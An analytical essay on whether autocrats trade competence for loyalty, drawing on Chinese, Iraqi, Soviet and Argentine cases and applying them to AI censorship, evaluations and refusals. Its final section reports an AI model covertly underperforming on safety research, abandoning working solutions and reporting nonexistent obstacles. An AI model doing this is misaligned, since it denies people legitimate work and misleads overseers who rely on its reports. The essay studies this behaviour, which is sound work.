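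The pattern also has more ordinary explanations. The party can compare many counties but only 31 provinces, so growth is a more useful yardstick for county leaders. Officials who reach provincial office have already passed many tests of competence, so candidates at that level differ less in ability. Provincial leaders also have political tasks that GDP does not measure.

The evidence for the lower ranks is also weaker than it looks. Su and Tao limited their study to provinces partly because biographies of city and county officials are often incomplete. A researcher who cannot see an official's connections may credit his promotion to growth that a patron helped to finance. *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* adds that growth affects the positions of lower officials but does not always bring them promotion. For mayors, studies that ignored connections have produced mixed results, according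 to *Do networks or performance impact the promotion of Chinese officials?*

### From officials to AI systems

None of these researchers studied AI, so what follows is an inference. If rulers treat machines as they treat officials, they would probably buy capable tools for routine administration and put tighter limits on those used near the centre of power. A county office could use the best available system to process tax returns and pension claims, and its superiors would judge the system by its results. Rulers would be more suspicious of software that vets candidates for high office or sorts the leadership's messages.

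A suspicious ruler need not choose a weaker AI system. The model proposed by Jia and colleagues implies that a ruler gains most from ability in officials he trusts. For AI, the equivalent of a shared career might be a domestic developer, state-supervised training, or a long record of use. A ruler who trusted a system for such reasons would want it to be especially capable near the centre, and might control it by limiting its permissions. If rulers instead keep AI weak, the leadership's own offices should use less capable systems than they could safely obtain.

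AI should also make the ruler's preference easier to see, because a ministry can run two systems on the same files and compare their mistakes. A party can't compare governors this way, since it can't give two of them the same province in the same year, so luck obscures much more of their ability. If a ministry knowingly picked the worse system, there would be fewer innocent explanations, though price would still be one.

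However, an office's rank may be a poor guide to how much its software could threaten a ruler. A brilliant county official controls only one county, but if every county uses the same AI system, whoever controls that system can see or alter records across the country, even though each office uses it only for routine work. China's 2025 guidance on government AI encourages this kind of sharing. The shared system might therefore threaten a ruler who gave counties wide discretion because no single county could threaten him.

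## Do outside threats make autocrats accept able subordinates? Evidence from armies and secret police

A ruler has more reason to fear an able general or secret police chief, who could arrest him, than an able provincial governor, so armies are a better place than provinces to look for evidence of that fear. A foreign enemy is usually expected to make a ruler promote able officers, who can win battles, while a threat at home is expected to make him promote loyal ones, who will obey an order to fire on protesters and won't join a coup. The standard reason, given in RAND (2025), is that an army built for one purpose is unsuitable for others. If foreign threats have the same effect on the choice of AI systems, rivalry with other states should make autocrats more willing to use capable ones.

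### A general who also has to face the enemy

McMahon and Slantchev deny that the ruler has to choose between loyalty and competence. In their model, he appoints a general of competence θ and gives him resources m, such as troops and weapons. The general decides whether to attempt a coup, and whoever then holds power must fight an outside threat of size T, which can be a foreign army or a domestic rebellion. The army's strength is θm. In a coup, it defeats the ruler's guards, whose strength is 1, with probability θm/(θm + 1). It defeats the outside threat with probability θm/(θm + T).

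Ruling the country would be worth 1 to the general. His privileges under the present ruler are worth b, and a coup costs him c. He gains from a coup only if he beats the ruler and then survives the outside threat as well, so he stays loyal if

T ≥ (θm/c)[θm/(θm + 1) − (b + c)]

In the example that McMahon and Slantchev chart (b = 0.25, c = 0.3, θ = 16), a ruler facing a threat of 1 would like an army of strength 3, but a general with such an army would turn on him, so he keeps it to about 2.2. If the threat grows to 4, he can safely build the army he wants, which has a strength of 4. The larger threat keeps the general loyal, but it also reduces the army's chance of winning from 69% to 50%.

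The ruler could instead appoint a less able general, as Egorov and Sonin's dictator does with his adviser. In an extension of the same example, a general half as able (θ = 8) facing a threat of 1 would stay loyal however many weapons the ruler gave him. But he would need resources of 0.23 to have a 65% chance of winning, whereas the abler general has a 69% chance with 0.14. In this model the ruler pays for weapons but not for skill, so he does better to appoint the best general and limit his weapons.

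Coups happen in the model only if the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. In the example, an army of strength 4 is loyal as long as the threat is at least 3.3. If the ruler prepares for a threat of 4 and the general sees that it is only 1, the general will attempt a coup. A ruler who underestimates the threat has a loyal army that is too weak for the war it has to fight.

In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, the political scientist Jack Paine considers armies that betray a ruler by standing aside during an uprising. He argues that rulers fear competent armies mainly because these armies often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little reason to save the ruler. A strong opposition therefore doesn't automatically lead a ruler to value competence. The ruler can count on a competent army only if the rebels are radical enough to threaten everyone in the regime,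 including the officers.

### Saddam Hussein's commanders

When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, Saddam Hussein had chosen many of its commanders from his own party, sect and home region. The army advanced so slowly that Iran had time to recover and push it back. Saddam replaced many of these commanders, and the army improved markedly.

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge has argued that a large foreign threat can outweigh a ruler's fear of a coup. Her argument implies that Saddam Hussein would remove his able generals once the war with Iran ended in 1988. McMahon and Slantchev expected him to keep them, and traced the 27 men who had served under him in the high command in 1987 and 1988. Eleven kept their posts, eight were promoted, two retired, two died and four could not be traced. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept 76% of those still alive.

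These generals' survival is some evidence against the idea that rulers tolerate able generals only during a war, but the sample is small and the peace was short. The career data end in 1990 or 1991, and Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The generals also came from groups Saddam trusted, so their survival does not show how he would have treated an equally able outsider.

Saddam may have thought his first choices were both loyal and competent until the war proved him wrong. A regime slogan held that the good military man was the good Baathist, or ruling party member, and he seems to have believed it. A ruler could make the same mistake about a politically reliable AI system, although a side-by-side test against other systems would reveal it without a war.

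In a 2015 book, Talmadge compared Iraq with North and South Vietnam and argued that coup-proofing makes authoritarian armies fight worse. South Vietnam's rulers faced an enemy that wanted to abolish their state, but they also feared their own generals, who overthrew and killed President Ngo Dinh Diem in 1963. A ruler under severe foreign threat may still consider his own officers the more urgent danger, so the threat may not be enough to make him accept able ones.

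### Why weak officers join the secret police

An officer of the Greek military police once said about recruitment, "We don't want clever people. We want mediocrities." Scharpf and Gläßel quote him in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (2020), but they think underachievers dominate partly because mediocre people have their own reasons to apply.

Argentina's Intelligence Battalion 601 directed the surveillance, kidnapping and killing of thousands of people between 1975 and 1983. A study of the unit covers all 4,287 officers who graduated from the army's academy between 1947 and 1975, 152 of whom served in the battalion, and records each officer's rank in his graduating class.

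An infantry officer who graduated at the top of his class had a 2.5% chance of serving in the battalion, compared with 9% for one who graduated at the bottom, after adjusting for age, training and home province. Class rank still explains only a small part of who joined, since more than nine in ten of the lowest-ranked graduates never did.

Scharpf and Gläßel attribute the difference to how armies promote officers. Argentina's army forced out officers whom it repeatedly passed over for promotion, and those with poor marks rarely got the advanced training they needed to reach the top. Secret police work was cruel and carried a stigma, so officers with good prospects avoided it, but weak officers could use it to show commitment and overtake their classmates. Members spent an average of almost three years in the battalion. Many gained admission to the army's Higher War School while serving there,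 and afterwards returned to regular units or joined the general staff.

The data support several steps of this account. Officers with poor marks were more likely to leave the army early and less likely to receive advanced training. But the general staff decided who could transfer, and the study compares officers who transferred with those who did not, rather than accepted applicants with rejected ones. It therefore cannot show how much of the pattern arose because weak officers volunteered and how much because commanders preferred them. Scharpf and Gläßel think both contributed. Their later book, *Making a Career in Dictatorship*, extends the argument to Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and The Gambia, and *The secret police playbook* summarises it.

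The Soviet secret police, the NKVD, is a common example of rule by the poorly educated. Egorov and Sonin quote figures on the schooling of its senior officers in 1934 and 1937. The longer series in Petrov (2001), *Les transformations du personnel des organes de sécurité soviétiques, 1922-1953*, looks rather different.

| Date | Senior NKVD officers | Primary schooling only | At least some higher education |
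|---|---|---|---|
| July 1934 | 96 | 41% | 16% |
| July 1937 | 113 | 36% | 12% |
| September 1938 | 150 | 43% | 10% |
| July 1939 | 153 | 19% | 38% |
| February 1941 | 182 | 19% | 34% |

In Petrov's reading, Stalin entrusted the mass arrests and executions of 1937 and 1938, known as the Great Terror, to half-educated men and got rid of them afterwards. Of the 322 people who held these senior posts between July 1934 and September 1938, 241 were later arrested. Their replacements were much better educated, so an analysis that stops at 1937 misses the largest change in the series.

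Schooling may be a poor measure of competence in this job. Many of the newcomers came straight from party or economic posts, and some could not do the work. Their superiors replaced those who could not with experienced policemen who had less schooling. Petrov concludes that the service valued experience and devotion more than education. The figures show that Stalin's secret police could operate with poorly educated leaders, but not that Stalin chose them because he feared educated ones.

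### The officers Stalin took back

Sonin and Zakharov, whose separate models both predict that dictators will avoid able subordinates, later looked for this pattern in Stalin's purge of the Red Army. For *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin, 2025), they compiled biographies of the roughly 1,860 officers who held a general's rank or its equivalent in 1936. Stalin's police arrested more than half of them within two years and executed at least 780.

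Among officers of the same rank, younger ones were in more danger. Zakharov and Sonin treat youth as a sign of ability, because an able officer reaches a given rank sooner. They also found that former senior tsarist officers were at higher risk. Competence alone can't explain either result. The Bolsheviks had doubted the loyalty of tsarist officers since the civil war, and Zakharov and Sonin note that young men may be more inclined to rebel.

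The risk also rose with rank. The purge removed 46% of brigade commanders, 60% of division commanders and 86% of corps commanders. Similarly, among Chinese officials, good results seem to help least near the top.

Stalin does not appear to have been reacting to a real plot. In Zakharov and Sonin's model, a ruler who has identified one conspirator arrests the people around him, while a ruler who has identified none spreads his arrests across the whole network so that no large group can form. Stalin's arrests fit the second pattern. Many former subordinates of Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the supposed ringleader, survived, and a general was hardly more likely to be arrested if his superior had been. A ruler who thinks this way might also restrict a capable AI system that had never done anything suspicious.

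As war approached, Stalin partly reversed the purge. At least 117 of the arrested officers went free without a conviction, most of them in 1939 and 1940, and at least 95 returned to service, often in their old posts. After Germany invaded in June 1941, younger officers, who had been more likely to be purged, became more likely to be promoted.

But the 95 were only about a tenth of those arrested. The releases also followed Stalin's decision to end the Great Terror and remove the NKVD's chief, Nikolai Yezhov, so the approach of war may not have been the main reason. The wartime promotions are better evidence that a foreign threat changed what Stalin looked for in an officer.

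Stalin could not bring back the men he had executed, but a ruler who shelves a capable AI system can restore it whenever he likes, provided he has kept a copy and people who know how to use it. He therefore loses less by being cautious. He might hold back a system in peacetime that he intends to use in a war, so peacetime restrictions would be a poor guide to what he would do under attack.

### Promotions in China's army

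The most detailed evidence on how a modern autocracy responds to different threats comes from China. In *How the Party Commands the Gun* (2022, final version 2024), Mattingly assembled data on more than 10,000 appointments in the People's Liberation Army. The main analysis covers 674 senior officers between 1978 and 2019. He measured loyalty by whether an officer served in a military region while the future top leader held a post there, and competence by training and combat experience.

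A Chinese officer with a tie to the top leader was 19 percentage points more likely to join the party's Central Committee, and one with combat experience was 31 points more likely. Training at a college or military academy added 13 points. The effects shrank but remained clear when Mattingly allowed for differences such as age and social background. So Chinese leaders have generally looked for officers who are both loyal and competent.

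The balance between generals with political ties and generals with combat experience changed with the threat. Mattingly counts two periods of domestic danger: the mass protests and leadership splits of 1987 and 1989, and the 2012 fall of Bo Xilai, a powerful provincial leader. Around these periods, the share of generals on the Central Committee who had ties to a top leader rose from 21% to 39%. After tension with the United States over Taiwan grew in the late 1990s, the share who had combat experience rose from 6% to 23%.

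These shifts depend on only a few episodes. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced the main results from Mattingly's data, then tried other definitions of the threat periods. The effect of domestic threats changed in size and sometimes reversed. The effect of foreign threats usually kept its direction but varied in strength. Mattingly has published a reply.

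The rise in combat experience may also reflect the officers' ages. By the 1990s, almost the only officers who had seen combat had fought against Vietnam, mostly as young men in and after 1979. Many of them would have reached the top ranks around the turn of the century whatever happened over Taiwan.

A master's thesis on cabinets in 41 autocracies between 1980 and 2016 argues that autocrats choose ministers in the same way, favouring loyalty when they face internal threats and technical competence when they face external ones. It extends the evidence to more countries, but ministers seldom command armed men, so it is less informative about the guardianship dilemma.

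China's leaders may also have had unusually little to fear from their commanders. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion last because their leaders and commanders learned to share power while fighting together. A ruler without that history might respond to a foreign threat much more cautiously than China's leaders have.

In China, ties to the army can make a civilian look dangerous. Jost and Mattingly (2025), in *Networks of coercion*, mapped the ties between civilian leaders and 34,140 officers from 1927 to 2014. Strong military ties improved a civilian's chance of reaching the Central Committee but reduced his chance of reaching the Politburo Standing Committee, especially if he was outside the top leader's circle. An official with close ties to whoever runs the state's most powerful AI might face the same suspicion, even if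 nobody distrusts the AI itself.

### The purges of China's high command

China's recent military purges are a test of whether rivalry with the United States protects able officers. In October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the Communist Party had expelled nine senior officers. They included He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and Miao Hua, who had run its political department. In January 2026 the ministry announced that it was investigating the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff.

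The public record shows the removals and the official accusations of corruption and indiscipline, but not Xi Jinping's reasons. According to China Leadership Monitor, the earlier purges fell on officers who handled procurement and personnel, and on executives of state arms companies, while Xi rarely dismissed operational commanders. It suggested that he may have needed the commanders' expertise, or that they may have handled less money and had fewer promotions to sell.

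If Xi spared commanders for their expertise, he was protecting competence. But they may have survived the purge because they had fewer opportunities for corruption, in which case their survival isn't evidence of how he weighs competence against loyalty. Purging corrupt procurement officers could even be an attempt to make the army more competent, because an officer who takes bribes may buy weapons that don't work.

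The removals in January 2026 are harder to explain as an effort to protect expertise, because Zhang and Liu were among the few senior officers who had fought in a war. Observers had also long considered Zhang an ally of Xi. Fear of able commanders could explain the removals, but so could a corruption case or a policy dispute, and nobody outside the leadership can tell which it was.

The Strategist's *With the promotion of new generals, Xi prioritises internal control* infers Xi's motives from who replaced the removed officers. But it also notes that officers born after 1970 have not yet reached the highest posts, and that deputies are filling many of the vacancies. Xi may be promoting whoever is available, regardless of the qualities he would prefer.

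Even so, the purges count against a simple version of the theory that outside threats make autocrats accept able subordinates. Xi removed two of his most experienced commanders, whatever they had done, despite competition with the United States.

### What carries over to a machine

Scharpf and Gläßel's explanation for mediocre secret police gives no reason to expect mediocre AI. Argentina's secret police attracted weak officers because the strong ones had better careers elsewhere. An AI system has no career to give up and needs no promise of promotion, so a ministry can use the best model it can obtain for work that able people avoid, such as reading dissidents' messages.

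The mechanism may still apply to the engineers who run the AI. Gifted programmers can usually find work that doesn't involve hunting dissidents, while mediocre ones have fewer alternatives. A secret police force could therefore have an excellent model and run it badly. The ruler could address this with higher pay or a more capable AI that needs fewer engineers, so the problem is not a reason to want a weaker system.

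The two kinds of competence in the formal models also correspond to different kinds of AI. McMahon and Slantchev's general is good at fighting, like a system that flies drones or attacks computer networks. Egorov and Sonin's adviser is good at judging whether the ruler's enemies will win, like a system that analyses intelligence. A foreign war makes skill at fighting more valuable, but it does not necessarily make a ruler more comfortable with a system that can detect how weak he is.

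McMahon and Slantchev's advice to hire the best general depends on skill being free. AI capability is expensive, particularly for a state that cannot buy the best chips, while connecting a system to one more database may cost little. Because only the product of skill and resources affects the outcome in their model, a ruler facing these prices might buy a moderately capable system and give it wide access. The comparison is limited because some tasks are beyond a weak system however much access it has.

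### Rivalry with the United States

A foreign enemy makes a strong army more useful to a ruler and can also make its officers more loyal. Rivalry with the United States likewise makes capable AI more useful, but it doesn't make the AI safer for the ruler if the AI has no stake in its own survival.

But the people who control the AI might hesitate to overthrow a ruler if the Americans could exploit the confusion. They could also exaggerate the American lead to persuade him to relax his limits on their systems. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who overestimates the threat gives his general enough strength for a coup. A ruler who overestimates American AI could make the same mistake with the head of his cyber forces.

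It is also unclear whether the technological rivalry is the kind of threat these theories describe. According to China Leadership Monitor, Chinese leaders had concluded by the mid-1980s that they no longer faced the danger of a major war, and told the army to prepare for limited clashes on the country's borders. A technological race is slower than an invasion. A ruler can fall behind for years and stay in office, while a protest or a split in the leadership could remove him within weeks. If he cares mainly about staying in power, the race may have little influence on which AI he allows near his own office.

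Rivalry could also have opposite effects in different parts of the state. The armed forces and export industries compete directly with foreigners, while censors and the leadership's bodyguards mostly do not. If foreign competition affects the choice of AI systems the way military threats are supposed to affect the choice of officers, a government should give its most capable systems to the armed forces and exporters, and keep tighter limits on those used by censors and bodyguards. If it restricts capability equally everywhere, rivalry is probably having little effect.

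The timing of changes in AI use would be a better test. A government that responds to foreign threats should let its army use more capable AI after a crisis over Taiwan or the release of a surprisingly strong American model. It should become more cautious with systems that could help a plotter after mass protests or an attempted coup. Researchers would have to choose these dates before looking at the results, since Mattingly's findings on domestic threats changed when other people defined the periods differently.

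American export controls make the theory harder to test. They are a sign of growing hostility, which under the theory should lead a state to use better AI, but they also deprive it of chips, so its agencies may use worse AI. To separate the two effects, one would have to compare the system an agency uses with the best one it could have obtained at the time, rather than with the best one in the world.

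A comparison with democracies would also help, because elected governments have foreign rivals too, but most have little reason to fear a coup. If democracies and autocracies give capable AI to their armies at the same pace after the same foreign shocks, rivalry affects both alike, and autocrats' fear of their subordinates is not holding them back. If autocracies lag in the same tasks despite having access to similar systems, that fear becomes a more plausible explanation.

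## Can obedience be built into an AI, and what does it cost in competence?

An autocrat may want two kinds of obedience from AI, and a model that is good at one can be bad at the other. He wants a public chatbot to refuse what the state forbids, such as a frank account of the Tiananmen protests. He also wants a system in his security ministry to do what officials tell it, including work its developers may have trained it to refuse.

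### Where a state can act on a model

A language model first learns from a large collection of text, so a state can begin by choosing that text. Users can't draw out a fact the model never learned, however cleverly they ask. But this method is crude, because a model that was never trained on text about a dissident can't help a censor recognise his name either.

States influence this stage even when they give developers no orders. *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* (Zuckerman, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* of text collections used to train AI. Documents from Chinese state media were more than ten times as common as those from Chinese Wikipedia. American models, including Claude and ChatGPT, also gave answers that favoured the Chinese government, especially when people asked in Chinese. Fortune (2026) notes that this does not show Beijing deliberately manipulated the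 models.

Developers then train the model further, either by showing it questions with the answers they want or by scoring its own answers and reinforcing the ones they approve of. This changes how the model tends to respond, though it may still know much of what it learned earlier. The effect is part of the model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model also gets the effect of its political training and has to retrain the model to remove it.

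A company can also put filters around the model. These are separate programs that check what users type and what the model answers, and block banned words or subjects. A censor can add a new scandal to the banned list within hours without changing the model. But the filters don't apply when people download the model and run it themselves.

A filter's mistakes mostly affect users who ask harmless questions. Suppose one question in a thousand is politically dangerous, and the model answers a tenth of those in a way the state forbids. A million questions then produce 100 forbidden answers, and a filter that catches 90% of them stops 90. If the filter also wrongly blocks 1% of the answers to ordinary questions, it blocks 9,990 harmless answers, or 111 for every forbidden answer it stops.

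Finally, engineers can limit a system to a closed set of sources, such as party documents and state newspapers. Software searches this library for relevant passages and instructs the model to answer from them. The method suits a state-built ideological assistant because officials can trace each answer to a document and change the library quickly. The model still writes the sentences, so it can misread a source or add something it learned in training. An official who asks why workers in a city are on strike will learn only what the library's editors included.

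### China's rules and pass marks

China uses most of these methods at once. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the nation's image. A company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. Pan and Xu (2026) report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that 238 services completed this process in 2024.

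The regulator also checks on companies after release. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other firms had improved the software that blocks politically sensitive and pornographic material.

A national standard, in force since 1 November 2025, sets tests for these duties. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks in the text a model generates. It classes eight as violations of socialist core values, from inciting subversion to spreading "false and harmful information". The others include discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy.

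| What the assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
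| Questions it should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark applies to the model's own output, before any other software processes it, so a developer can't pass by putting a strict filter around an uncensored model. Companies still need filters, and the standard's reference methods call for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week.

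The limit on refusals matters as much as the requirement to refuse. A model should answer some questions about China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, so one that avoided politics altogether would fail. To pass, a model has to recognise which questions are dangerous and give acceptable answers to the rest.

Passing both tests takes some competence. Suppose a model gives every question a suspicion score and refuses those above a cut-off. If the scores of dangerous and harmless questions follow bell curves of equal width, the model can pass both tests only if the two averages are at least 3.3 standard deviations apart. A model that distinguishes them less well will fail at least one test wherever its developers set the cut-off, so a ruler who wants this kind of obedience may need a more capable model.

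Companies that have to meet the standard helped write it, including DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. This may explain why its pass marks still allow useful products. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, which published an English translation, says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because competition is fierce and companies release new models quickly.

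The standard also tells developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which offers some protection against hidden loyalties. But it defines generative AI services as those offered to the public. A model the police run only for their own analysts appears to fall outside that definition, so China's strictest published tests may provide little information about the systems closest to its leaders.

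### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu asked 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 or 2025, four of them Chinese and five American. The questions came from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Pan and Xu asked each model every question 100 times, each time in a separate conversation.

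When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. But censorship does not always produce more false answers. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were completely wrong only about 8% of the time, and BaiChuan mostly refused to answer instead.

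Censored training data probably doesn't fully explain the pattern. Chinese developers use more Chinese text, and decades of censorship have removed many events from it, so their models could refuse more often without the developers intending it. But if that were the whole explanation, the same model should refuse far less in English. The models refused somewhat less in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. A general lack of skill or money is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap between the two groups shrank sharply on 30 less sensitive topics.

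ChatGLM, the least censored of the four, was based on a version released before the 2023 rules took effect. We would expect this if the rules caused the refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

American models are not neutral either. A 2025 study, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it tested. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticizing governments. The models refused 34% of requests about restrictive governments and 14% of those about permissive ones. A ruler may therefore get some of the compliance he wants from foreign models whose developers have never dealt with him.

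Even Chinese models do not reliably refuse everything Beijing forbids. Oliver Lopez, a student at the University of Edinburgh, tested models for an essay published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in November 2026. They wrote hate speech when he asked for it in minority languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian. China has banned online incitement of ethnic hatred since 2017, and a broad law on ethnic unity took effect in 2026.

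Lopez thinks the state has made progress in collecting minority-language data but that the commercial models people use have not benefited. The national standard may also leave a gap, because it calls for testing in every language a service supports, and a company that does not list Kazakh might never test it. Here the models disobey because too little work has gone into Kazakh, and a model that was better at Kazakh would probably be easier to censor in that language.

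### Skill lost on politics and skill lost in general

Political training clearly makes models worse at answering political questions. Much of that loss falls on the public, as the censors intend, but it can also hurt the state. An official preparing for the anniversary of a protest needs to know what happened, and a model that refuses a third of sensitive questions and gets others entirely wrong is little help. The security ministry could avoid this by giving its staff a version without the political training, but someone could then leak that better-informed model.

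The evidence suggests that any harm political training does to a model's performance on unrelated work, such as mathematics or coding, is small. In July 2024, ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* found that leading Chinese models came close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship. More recently, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

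Equal scores do not prove that censorship left DeepSeek's performance unharmed, since it might have done better without it. A proper test would train one model twice, with and without the political material, and compare the results. The closest controlled evidence concerns other kinds of behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods greatly reduced the faults and largely preserved general capability, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In the *Loyal Agents* experiments, training a model to protect its user likewise did not make it worse at mathematics.

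In CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek, political words in a request did affect how the model handled ordinary coding tasks. The model wrote insecure code in 19% of cases when the request contained no political words, and in about 27% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. It refused to write code for the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong in 45% of cases.

CrowdStrike ran its own copy of the model, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not have caused these differences. It suggested they were an unintended side effect of political training, but could not show this. The extra flaws appeared only when the prompt mentioned something sensitive, so they are not a general loss of skill. They would still be a problem for a regime, because its officials constantly work on sensitive subjects. A police force in Tibet, for example, might get worse software because its prompt says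 where the software will be used.

Filters can reduce an AI's competence more generally. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, because its safeguards blocked some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one programming test, this happened every time. These safeguards target misuse, but a political filter could interrupt harmless work in the same way.

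The AI company Hugging Face met this problem in July 2026 while investigating an attack on its systems. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* recounts that the company's staff first tried leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the analysis because it contained real attack code. They then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, on their own computers and reconstructed the attack. A censor who has to read banned essays would have a similar difficulty with a politically filtered model, and would need a version that can handle material the public may not see.

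### Do more capable models refuse more?

A foreign AI model may refuse to help an autocrat with some of his plans. The political scientist Andy Hall tested this in *The Dictatorship Eval* in March 2026. He gave five leading models 138 requests based on what authoritarian rulers and unscrupulous AI companies might want, such as help with mass surveillance or disinformation. He counted a model as resisting if it refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part of a request. Other AI models scored the responses, and Hall had not yet checked their scores against human judgements.

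Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, and Gemini resisted most. Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. But when Hall asked for routine changes to software whose code openly served an authoritarian purpose, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. A government that breaks repression into small programming jobs might therefore meet little resistance, at least from the models of early 2026.

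By July the test covered 20 models and 103 new scenarios. *The Alignment Tax* compares the results with capability scores. Claude Fable 5, the best at programming, resisted 91% of requests, while Llama 4 Maverick, which the article rates as the worst, resisted none. The article concludes that the market is splitting between capable models that refuse and weak ones that obey. If that were right, a dictator would have to choose between competence and obedience.

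However, many of the article's capability scores are its own estimates, and it reports that Llama 4 Maverick refused every direct request despite an overall resistance score of zero. The published coding scores and the overall resistance scores are more useful, and they include six models of nearly equal skill.

| Model | Developer | Coding score | Requests resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 82% | 85% |
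| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 81% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 81% | 53% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 80% | 47% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 79% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 81% | 12% |

Among models of nearly equal skill, resistance ranges from 12% to 85%, so most of the apparent link between skill and resistance comes from who built the model. A dictator who wants a model that programs well and rarely refuses can use DeepSeek V4 Pro. The developer's nationality does not determine how much a model resists, since the Chinese model Kimi K3 resisted 90% of requests.

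Part of the link remains among models from a single developer. OpenAI's scores rose from 76% for GPT-5.4 to 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and DeepSeek's rose from 1% to 12% between V3.2 and V4 Pro. Newer models may recognise an authoritarian purpose more easily, but their developers may also have changed the training. Hall wrote in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Anthropic had begun to train and test Claude on his evaluation, so Claude's later scores partly reflect that training.

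Hall's results also suggest that a model needs some skill to resist. It cannot object to a blacklist of dissidents if it doesn't recognise that the code it is given is one. The same skill might help a model trained by the regime recognise that an innocent-looking request from a colonel was a step towards a coup. Capability may therefore strengthen whatever loyalties the training has produced, which would help a ruler who controls the training but hurt one who rents his AI from a company that disapproves of him.

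### Quiet underperformance

When a model refuses openly, its user at least knows to find another tool. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had covertly done worse work on some tasks. Staff using it for AI safety research had seen it abandon working solutions and report obstacles that did not exist. One project was stuck for days until they switched models, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

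OpenAI then prepared pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

Open refusals explain little of the gap. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news article on the study, reports that the gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI removed the refusals, and 4.7 after it also removed cases in which Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every case in which that reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt.

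The more capable model was less dependable, but this may not be an example of the loyalty-competence trade-off. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was deliberately obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Much of the work involved attacking or misleading other models to test them, which resembles tasks that developers train models to refuse. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger.

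The gap also grew during training, from close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, to 6 points by the end. OpenAI found that one automatic grader sometimes scored quiet underperformance above both open refusal and full effort, but could not establish that this grader caused the gap. A training mistake like this could affect either a capable model or a weak one.

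For a police ministry, this would be harder to deal with than refusal. If a system returns a short list of suspects, its operators can't easily tell whether the files contain few suspects or the system didn't search them thoroughly. They could copy OpenAI's method and give it the same files twice, labelled first as a hunt for dissidents and then as a search for tax evaders. But the ministry would have to suspect a problem first, and in normal use OpenAI's staff found outright decisions to withhold help in only 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of requests for capabilities research.

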